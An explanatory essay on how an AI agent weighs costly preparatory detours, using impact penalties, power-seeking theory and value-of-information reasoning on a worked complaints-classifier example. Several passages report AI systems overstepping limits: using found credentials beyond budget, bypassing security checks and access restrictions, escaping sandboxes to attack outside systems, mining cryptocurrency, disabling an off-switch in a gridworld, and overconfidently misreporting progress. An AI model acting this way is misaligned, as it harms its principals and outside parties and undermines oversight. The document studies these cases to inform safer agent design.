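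A range can be more useful than a single figure if it is wide enough. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested ranges that were supposed to contain the true token count 90% of the time. Before a run started, the models' own ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a separate statistical predictor trained on records of past runs. Once the run was under way, these figures rose to 77.0% for the models and 91.2% for the predictor. An agent should therefore treat its first estimate for the classifier as provisional, even if it comes with a range.

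Time forecasts, by contrast, have tended to be too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's typical estimate for short tasks was about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. On six longer tasks that involved tools, the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Newer models do better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks and found that they were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were still too high. Sol's averaged about three times the actual running time for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error.

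Errors this large would not make the training miss the manager's deadline. If the 9-hour training run took 2.6 times as long, it would last about 23 hours, and there are more than 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. But the median AgentTime task took each model between 6 and 13 minutes when nobody set a duration, so these results are weak evidence about jobs that last all night.

Forecasts of success have been worse, at least on difficult programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 hard coding tasks and asked other copies of the same models to estimate the chance that each attempt would succeed. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and its estimates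 before the work began averaged 99%. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

Overconfidence can also keep an agent working on a preparation that has already failed. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, one agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method scored about 17 and the existing method it was meant to beat scored 3,395. It kept launching jobs without comparing the two scores.

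Models may be better at acting on their estimates of success than at making them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models accepted or declined contracts for work. Their choices made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models still chose badly. A record of past results can correct this kind of error. When Ding and colleagues used a model's earlier results to adjust its stated confidence on factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 62 percentage points to 3.

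### What a wrong estimate does to the decision

The table shows how the case for the classifier changes if the $240 estimate is wrong. The last column gives the chance of recurrence at which the two routes tie, for an agent that must decide on Friday for the whole year.

| Actual price of training | Batches needed for it to pay | Chance of recurrence needed |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 3 | 10% |
| $240 | 5 | 29% |
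| $480 | 9 | 66% |

Doubling the price moves the break-even point from the fifth batch to the ninth, since 480 ÷ 58 is about 8.3. Whether this matters depends on how many batches arrive. If the agent knew that the complaints came every month, the twelve batches would save $696 before the cost of training, so training would be the right choice even at $480. With seven batches, the same error would turn an expected gain of $166 into a loss of $74. At the agent's 25% chance of recurrence, a price of $480 would make the case for the direct route even stronger, while a price of $120 would make training the better choice.

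An error that changes the costs of both routes in the same proportion does not move the break-even point. If every cost is twice the agent's estimate, training costs $480 and saves $116 per batch. The manager's bill doubles, but the classifier still pays for itself from the fifth batch. The errors will probably differ, though, because the agent can measure the cost of labelling after the first hundred complaints, whereas a training run may involve failed attempts that it did not foresee.

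If the preparation might fail completely, the agent should multiply the saving per use by the chance of success, then divide the preparation cost by the result. In the coding study, GPT-5.2-Codex's predicted success rate was 73% and its actual rate was 35%. At 73%, the classifier saves an expected $42.34 a batch and recovers its cost in six batches, while at 35% it saves an expected $20.30 and takes 12, a whole year's worth. Training a classifier to sort complaints is easier than the study's tasks, but the example shows how far an overconfident forecast can understate the number of batches needed.

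A small trial can improve an estimate cheaply. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, predicted what the model Kimi K3 would spend on a coding task under different instructions and levels of reasoning effort. Predictions based only on results from other tasks had a typical error of 161%. One trial run on the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it only to 25%. Even after one trial, Smékal had to multiply the predictions by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. The study used only five tasks, so the multiplier may not hold elsewhere. Applying it to the classifier would mean allowing about $460 for the training and expecting the training to pay for itself from the eighth batch.

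The agent could run such a trial by training a rough classifier on a few hundred complaints. Russell and Wefald's test also applies to the cost of the trial. If the manager has already said that the job will happen only once, the training would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $58, so the agent can skip the trial unless a price that low is realistic.

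## Counting what the agent acquires and changes along the way

A break-even calculation treats two $240 detours to train the complaints classifier as equal, even if they leave the manager in very different positions on Monday. One agent might return the rented machine and hand over the classifier. Another might leave the machine running, keep an access key to the customer database, and replace a software library that another team relies on.

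Some of what the agent leaves behind can keep costing money. If the $240 were all rent for nine hours, the machine would cost about $26.67 an hour. If training ended at 3 a.m. Saturday and nobody switched the machine off until 9 a.m. Monday, the extra 54 hours would add $1,440 to the bill. The access key costs nothing to keep, but anyone who steals it can read the complaints.

An agent can also seriously overstep its authority while spending very little. *RSIGym* (2026), which presents a test environment for agents that do AI research, describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came across credentials for its own model. It used them to reach about 14 models outside the project's budget and made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06 in total, before the researchers stopped the run. The agent had found a way to spend money that its budget didn't record.

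### Penalising lost options

Researchers developed the main methods for measuring such changes well before 2025, mostly in small simulated worlds. Their approach, impact regularization, subtracts an impact penalty from an agent's reward when the agent changes what can be done in its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette but will walk around a vase, because the penalty for knocking the vase over outweighs the few seconds saved.

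Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by the options an agent destroys. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already in y, falls as the trip gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. For a current state x, a baseline state b and N possible states, relative reachability is

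d(x, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0)

where the sum runs over every state y. The "max" sets any gain to zero, so the agent pays for states that have become harder to reach and gets no credit for those that have become easier.

One experiment uses a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, in which a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the side and can still move it later. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move, so without a further penalty it takes the shortest path.

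A simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable did not help. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, so both received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more because the agent can then no longer reach any arrangement with the box elsewhere. On a scale where the short path scores 0 and the safe path scores 1, the simpler penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1.

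### Penalising gains as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with auxiliary goals, a set of extra goals that the agent is not actually pursuing. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

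R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars make a gain in ability count as much as a loss.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses so that people can still correct the agent. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so blocking its own off-switch counts as a large gain in ability. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

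Turner and Hadfield-Menell's team tested this in a gridworld where the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, the full method left the switch alone, so it never reached the goal. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and so did relative reachability. The full method also behaved well in the other four gridworlds. In a box-pushing world, a simpler version needed only five random auxiliary goals, probably because wedging a box into a corner interferes with many goals at once.

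In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from gridworlds, which have only dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. In SafeLife, patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but its task reward does not protect the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, generated without information about the green cells.

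In the SafeLife task where new cells appeared at random, the penalised agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. The penalty worked less well in other tasks. It removed only about a quarter of the side effects in one, and in another it removed 37% but also lowered the reward. These figures support the method in a fairly complicated game, but an office network is very different from SafeLife.

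### The complaints job under each penalty

Suppose three auxiliary goals matter on Monday: sorting next month's batch for under $10, running another team's program on the company server, and starting a new training run within a minute. If the agent does nothing over the weekend, the invented scores for these goals are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. They add up to 1, so the divisor in Turner's formula is 1 and can be ignored.

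Keeping the classifier raises the score for next month's batch to 0.9. Leaving a machine running raises the score for a new training run to 1. Replacing the shared library lowers the other team's score to 0.3.

| What the detour leaves behind | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the agent returns the machine and deletes the classifier | 0 | 0 |
| The classifier | 0 | 0.8 |
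| The classifier and a running machine | 0 | 1.8 |
| The classifier and a replaced library | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The column for losses applies relative reachability's rule to goals instead of states. It counts the damaged library but not anything the agent has acquired. Attainable utility preservation also penalises the classifier, even though the manager might be glad to have it. Neither penalty would count the access key, because none of the three goals involves the customer database.

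Both measures also leave out the $240 if the agent rents a machine, returns it and keeps nothing. A designer could add "have $240 left in the account" as another goal, but counting dollars directly is simpler. An agent therefore needs a spending limit as well as some measure of impact.

### Preserving the ability to do later jobs

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a practical reason to care about side effects, which is that the principal may want something else done afterwards. Their basic method pays the agent a bonus for leaving possible future tasks easy to complete. In simplified form, at the end of the current task, the bonus is

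β × Σ F(i) × γ^n(i)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, n(i) is the number of steps it would take from the current state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1.

This formula rewards speculative preparation. Training a classifier raises the bonus because it shortens next month's job, even if no one asked for the classifier. The formula also encourages interference. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a human could eat it, because a future task might involve the dish.

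To remove this incentive, the researchers added an imaginary reference agent that had done nothing and replaced n(i) with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The bonus falls if the detour makes a future job slower, but stays the same if the detour makes the job faster, because the reference agent is still slow. In worlds without chance events, the result is equivalent to relative reachability, so the classifier earns neither a bonus nor a penalty.

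The corrected method left the sushi alone and also prevented side effects. In a puzzle with two boxes, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode and the exact version of the method caused none. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes. An approximate version could handle them but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

Designers sometimes want an agent to prepare for later jobs. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a simulated robot that moves coloured blocks. A planner that considered one task at a time put a block where the next task needed space, and had to move it again. A planner that estimated how much work future tasks would take did slightly more work at the start to put the block somewhere better. Preparing like this makes sense when the robot's tasks come from a known set. The complaints agent has only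 a 25% guess about next month, and the manager could tell it the answer.

### Choosing the baseline

The effect of an impact penalty depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, which can also lead it to take someone's sushi off the belt. A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this but can make the agent undo its own work. In another of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back and let it break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

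Turner's formula instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This keeps the vase safe, but it gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 example, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The formula can penalize the agent for this risk when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes it, because once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing.

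The same is true of a rented machine. The agent may be penalized on Friday for starting a machine that would run all weekend, but it then has no reason to switch the machine off on Saturday. A baseline fixed at the start of the job would give it a reason to do so, but might also give it a reason to delete the sorted complaints once it had received credit for them.

For preparatory detours, the direct route makes a better baseline. Both routes produce the sorted complaints the manager asked for, so the only differences are the classifier, the machine and any access keys. This baseline fits the decision the manager faces, although it depends on the task, which Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid.

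### Many small steps

Comparing one action at a time can also make an acquisition look trivial. In an example from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, the agent has one auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which earns one point per time step. Disabling the off-switch is worth a total of 1/(1 − γ) points, or 250 with the paper's discount of 0.996. But if the agent could disable the switch just as well one step later, it loses only one point by waiting, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Similarly, renting a machine now is barely different from renting it a minute later. The paper's solution is to compare what would happen over several further steps if the agent did nothing.

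A fixed threshold creates a similar loophole. If an agent must ask only about actions with an impact above 0.05, it can take twenty steps of 0.04 each and reach a total of 0.8 without asking. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the rule, since large jobs naturally consist of small steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case of this problem involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Its user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on required a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up.

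In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, it bypassed the check and openly stated that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The company paused access to the model and later restored it with some further training and a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it.

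The same month, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts. Agents in internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environments and set up an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, and about 700 joined an attack on the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had acquired internet access and a way to work together, neither of which would have added much to a bill.

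An agent that must stay within a limit should therefore keep a running total of what it acquires and changes from the start of the job. Software outside the agent should keep the same total, because an agent that can work around a security check might also work around its own records.

### Why an agent might take more than the task needs

Money, computing power and access are useful for almost any purpose. The instrumental convergence thesis is the more general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, they define the power of a state as its average value over a wide range of goals. They prove that in many environments, the best behaviour for a randomly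 chosen goal tends to lead towards states with more power.

To see why, suppose a road forks, with the left branch leading to one outcome and the right branch to a choice of three, and a random goal gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The left branch is worth 1/2 on average, while the right is worth 3/4 because the agent can choose the best of its three outcomes. The best of all four outcomes is also on the right for three-quarters of goals. By this reasoning, general-purpose resources such as a running server deserve more scrutiny than a classifier that can only sort complaints into this company's 12 categories.

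The theorem describes ideal behaviour for goals drawn at random. It does not predict what a particular agent will do, because developers train real models imperfectly and towards particular goals. Even within the mathematics, an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be the best one. An appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour" gives counterexamples.

Philosophers disagree about how much remains of the thesis. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow holds that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards particular choices, without guaranteeing any of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a version strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth"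 in the thesis and separates three versions of different strengths. A manager's budget makes sense even if only a weaker version is true, because a mild tendency to collect spare resources could become expensive over thousands of jobs.

At least one agent has reportedly taken computing power that nobody asked it to take. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a model from Alibaba. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept recurring, the developers compared them with the model's logs and found that ROME had started the activity itself while running code. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency.

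According to the report, the agent was not asked to do any of this and did not need to for its tasks. The report is good evidence that agents can acquire resources without being asked, though it is the developers' own account. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", but mining cryptocurrency is not an obvious way to finish a task that doesn't require cryptocurrency.

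Tests of a newer model suggest a more ordinary cause, which is that an agent may cross a line when it has no other way to finish its task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from the AI security company Gray Swan, which put the model Beam in situations where it could finish a task honestly or by crossing a stated line. When Beam could solve a hacking exercise within its permitted scope, it stayed there in all five attempts. When the only solution lay outside the scope, it went outside in four of five. Beam also overwrote a shared software registry in three of five attempts when nothing else would unblock its task.

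Five attempts per situation are too few for a reliable rate, but OpenAI's persistent model fits the same pattern. In a commentary on that incident, Mowshowitz sees early instrumental convergence in a model that gets around restrictions to complete its assigned task. He objects that OpenAI's safeguards mostly catch the attempts without removing the motive. If blocked tasks are a common cause, an agent should treat being blocked as a reason to check in, even if getting around the block would take no extra resources.

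### Using the penalty as a reason to ask

A penalty subtracted from reward needs a weight, and too high a weight can keep the agent from doing useful work. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when researchers set the weight too high. In the 2019 gridworlds, finishing the task ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, where λ is the weight, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

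The classifier has the same problem. If the complaints recur monthly, it saves $456 over the year, and keeping it has an impact of 0.8. At a weight of $300 per unit of impact, the agent deducts $240 and still trains the classifier. At $600 it deducts $480, more than the saving, so it doesn't train the classifier, although the manager would have wanted it to. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that penalising gains can get in the way of desirable change.

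A designer can't safely leave the weight to the model's judgment either. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Every model in it drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and a manager may well have different priorities.

The agent can instead use the impact score to decide when to check in, so it no longer needs an exchange rate between dollars and impact. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's score of 0.8 means the agent asks the manager, who decides whether the tool is welcome. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary question, whereas too heavy a penalty costs the manager a year of savings without the manager's knowledge. The threshold can also work with a rough score. This matters because *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple worlds that the agent can fully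 observe.

Work since 2025 has made some of this practical for language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with ratings from several overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty measures how far the overseers' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of a safe default. If the default is to defer to someone else, a heavy enough penalty makes the agent hand over the decision.

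Their method also adjusts the weight as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a target violation rate of 10%, one full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty. With a 10% target, it fell to 10.9%, while the average game score fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The method depends on someone reporting the losses, so a manager who never says "you should have asked me" would gradually make the agent bolder.

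Labelling tools by their effects takes less work than estimating impact. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, mark each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. They count spending money, deleting data and sending messages as destructive, and require the user's confirmation first. The agent would therefore ask before renting the training machine. But a ten-cent purchase would get the same label, and creating an access key might count as ordinary writing because someone can revoke the key later. The small models they trained also only partly extended the habit of asking to unfamiliar tools.

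A label describes an action at the moment the agent takes it, so it doesn't show whether a machine was left running. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose deducting points from an agent's budget for as long as it holds extra access. The budget refills over time, and more powerful access uses more points. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3, and to administer a system 9. The agent can stop the deductions by giving the access back. Otherwise, it loses the access when a time limit expires. When the budget runs out, the agent sends the owner a single request covering everything it still needs.

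Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal. They note that an agent has no natural reason to save its points, so software outside the agent must enforce the limit. They also cite one company's finding that users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission requests. Some of those requests were probably reasonable, but the figure is consistent with OpenAI's warning about habitual approval. An agent can use an impact score to identify a change worth mentioning to the manager, but it still has to judge whether the change is worth an interruption.

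## Deciding whether to ask, go ahead or do without

On Friday evening the agent has estimated the manager's limit, the savings and the side effects, but it doesn't know whether the complaints will come back, and the manager probably does. The agent can train the classifier without asking, label the batch directly, or ask the manager, which would take some of the manager's attention.

### What an answer is worth

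The value of information is how much better the expected result is if the agent learns the answer before choosing. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to calculate it by considering probabilities and economic stakes together. As with research into the price of training, an answer has no value if it can't change the agent's choice.

An agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the interruption cost, which is the monetary cost to the principal of the attention and delay the question involves. For the complaints job, suppose the question takes 15 minutes of a manager's time at $80 an hour, or $20. Delay adds nothing to this if the manager replies by Sunday evening, because nine hours of training would still finish before Monday's deadline.

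Let p be the chance that the job recurs. If the agent would otherwise label every batch directly, the answer changes its plan only when the job recurs, and then saves $456. The answer is therefore worth 456p on average. If the agent would otherwise train the classifier, the answer helps only when the job happens once, and is worth 182(1 − p). A sensible agent would already have picked the better of the two routes, so the value of the answer is the smaller amount:

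value of the answer = min(456p, 182(1 − p))

At p = 0.25 the two amounts are $114 and $136.50, so the answer is worth $114, nearly six times what the question costs. The answer's value peaks at about $130 when p = 0.285, where the two routes tie, and falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way.

With a $20 interruption cost, asking first is better than never asking when p is between about 0.04 and 0.89. The range is lopsided because a missed detour costs $456 and a needless one only $182. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the job has a 5% chance of recurring, but not when it has a 95% chance. If the manager is busier and an interruption costs $60, the range shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.67. If an interruption costs more than about $130, asking before the work starts isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

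The manager's answer is worth $114 only if it is always right. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* calls this figure the expected value of perfect information and treats it as an upper limit on what any investigation is worth. If the answer were right only 90% of the time, it would be worth about $89. The $114 figure also depends on a manager who expects more complaints approving the training. If only half of such managers would, the answer is worth $57, which is still enough to justify asking.

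### An early assistant that could ask

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a prototype assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

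Horvitz gave each option two utilities, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then

expected utility of an option = p × utility if wanted + (1 − p) × utility if unwanted

The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against p. Doing nothing is best when p is near 0, and acting is best when p is near 1. Asking is slightly worse than the right choice at each end but much better than the wrong one, so its line is the highest in the middle. It crosses the line for doing nothing at the threshold for asking, and the line for acting at the threshold for acting. In the complaints job, these thresholds are the 0.04 and 0.89 already calculated.

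The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should require a higher probability before it acts. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or simply set the two thresholds. A manager could also set the thresholds for an agent directly, without working out how much harm an interruption does.

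Horvitz's 12 principles also include an option between asking and acting, which is for an unsure system to do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. The complaints agent can label this weekend's batch, which the manager certainly wants, and leave next month's for later.

### Four policies for the complaints job

The agent can label the batch directly and ask a deferred question in its final report: whether more complaints will follow, since a classifier would then save money. The table compares this option with the alternatives, counting the $20 interruption cost for asking first and nothing for a question in a report that the manager will read anyway.

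| Policy | The job happens once | The job recurs | Expected cost at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier without asking | $242 | $264 | $247.50 |
| Label every batch directly | $60 | $720 | $225 |
| Ask first, then take the better route | $80 | $284 | $131 |
| Label this batch, ask in the final report | $60 | $322 | $125.50 |

Asking at either time saves far more than choosing the better time to ask. Deferring the question is $5.50 cheaper on average than asking first. Waiting avoids a $20 interruption but gives up the $58 that the classifier would have saved on the first batch if the job recurs. At a 25% chance of recurrence, that loss averages $14.50. If reading the extra line in the report cost the manager more than $5.50, asking first would be cheaper.

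More generally, deferring is cheaper when p times the saving on the current batch is less than the cost of interrupting now. At the same prices, and on cost alone, the agent should defer the question if it thinks recurrence is less than about 34% likely, ask first between 34% and 89%, and train without asking above 89%.

Asking first is also better when the first batch is larger. Suppose this weekend's batch has 6,000 complaints and any later ones have the usual 3,000. Labelling the first batch directly would cost $120, and the classifier would save $116 of that. The expected cost is $176.50 if the agent asks first and $185.50 if it defers, so it should interrupt the manager even though the chance of recurrence is still only 25%.

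Deferring the question to the final report makes no sense if this batch needs the detour. If the labelling model kept confusing two of the 12 categories and only a trained classifier could separate them, the agent would deliver a badly sorted batch along with its question. Even when the direct route works, an answer can lose value as the agent commits to more work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measures this loss directly.

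Waiting for a second batch before training, without asking, would cost the same $125.50 on average. But a second batch shows only that the job recurs, while asking the manager can settle both whether it will recur and whether the manager will pay $240 for training.

### Letting a model price its own questions

A manager's request rarely includes numbers such as p and the $456. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate them. At each turn, the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the likely answers, works out what it would do after each one, and averages the improvement in the result. If the best question's average improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question, the model asks it. Otherwise, the model acts.

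Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two guessing games, a flight recommendation task and an online shop with vague requests. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide for itself, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

In the flight task, GPT-4.1 saw a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. When the penalty for asking was small, it scored 0.36 after asking an average of 1.5 questions. A fixed policy needed four questions to reach the same score. With a 90% confidence threshold, the model asked 2.8 questions and scored 0.24. It scored 0.17 when it never asked.

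The two guessing games show why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking. Identifying an animal earned a reward of 1 and diagnosing a patient earned 10, with the same penalty per question. In one example, the value-of-information method guessed the animal correctly after 8 questions, at 55% confidence, while the threshold method asked 17 questions before making the same guess. With the patient, the threshold method stopped after 9 questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method asked 13 and got it right.

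A confidence threshold would cause the same problem in the complaints job. An agent that is 75% sure the job will happen only once would make the same decision about asking, even if the wrong route wasted $400 instead of $4.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a series of tests with Gemini on the guessing games, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which was worse than the score of 0 for never asking.

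Inaccurate probabilities may explain some of the excess questions, and the models' probabilities were less reliable in the diagnosis task than in the animal game. The tests also used predefined questions and simple costs that the researchers supplied. A real agent has to think of the question about recurring complaints and then guess that it costs this manager $20.

### When the user can correct the agent

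Those experiments ended as soon as the model acted. Real users often see a result and ask for changes, so acting can also reveal what they want. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system called REVOIR that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting now and possibly receiving a correction, after subtracting the effort each would require from the user.

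The main test used ambiguous factual questions, such as one about a film with several remakes. REVOIR kept five guesses about what the user meant and gave each a weight. For each guess, it then simulated how a user who meant that would answer a question or correct a reply. Another language model played the actual user. In one version of the test, REVOIR's first reply was final, and in the other the user could reject it and explain why.

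The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The first column of numbers comes from the version with final replies, and the others from the version with corrections. REVOIR and the information-gain method used the same limits on how much the user would read and write without a penalty.

| Method | Questions, reply final | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Correctness with corrections (0 to 1) |
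|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.567 |
| Model decides after reasoning | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask for the largest gain in information | 6.9 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked half as many questions, and the total of questions and corrections fell from 4.4 to 3.5. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total. REVOIR's advantage was that it took less effort from the user, since the top three methods had almost identical correctness scores. With the tightest limits on reading and writing, even REVOIR's total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, although it asked fewer questions.

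Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking, where a user has unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half of the user's preferences. A policy of always asking satisfied roughly as many but asked eleven times as many questions. A model that other researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44%. With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59%, but some of that gain came from the examples rather than from better decisions about when to ask.

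When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very little at the higher reasoning settings. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reasons longer will also consider whether it needs the user's input.

These savings may not carry over to people, because the users were simulated. Human reviewers agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 replies it accepted but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected, so real users might correct the agent less often. REVOIR still worked when simulated users sometimes gave answers like "Just go with your best guess", even though it didn't account for such answers.

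For the complaints job, the manager's ability to correct the agent afterwards favours labelling the complaints directly and asking later whether the job will recur. If the manager replies that the complaints come every month, the agent has lost only the $58 it could have saved on one batch. If the agent trains the classifier first and the manager replies that the job was a one-off, it is too late to recover $182. If all $240 were rent for the machine, even a manager who stopped the training after three hours would have paid $80.

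### When the detour would probably pay

All of these calculations weigh the demand on the manager's attention against the expected improvement in the decision, and the agent should ask only when the improvement justifies the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies this idea strictly. It caps the number of questions and adds a penalty of 1 − v/10 for each one, where v is a score for how useful the answer should be. A question with a score of 9 adds a penalty of 0.1, and one with a score of 2 adds 0.8. Requests for confirmation also count as interruptions.

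Suppose the agent finds a monthly complaints review in the manager's calendar and raises its estimate of the chance of recurrence to 95%. The answer to its question is now worth $182 × 0.05 = $9.10, less than the $20 cost of interrupting the manager. On this view, the agent should train the classifier without asking. The manager would save $456 in 19 cases out of 20 and would probably be pleased.

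The opposing view is that the agent has no right to spend the $240, however good the odds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, base this view on agency law, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. In their example, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives and deletes some messages. It removes nothing important, but it has made a decision the user had reserved. OpenAI's rule that an agent must keep to its agreed scope, even when exceeding it seems to help the user, fits this view.

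The cost-benefit argument is weakest where it relies on the agent's own estimate. If the agent estimates a 95% chance of recurrence but the true chance is 70%, the answer is worth $54.60 and the agent should have asked. The more overconfident an agent is, the more often it will skip questions that could have corrected it. Models overestimate their own success at coding, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

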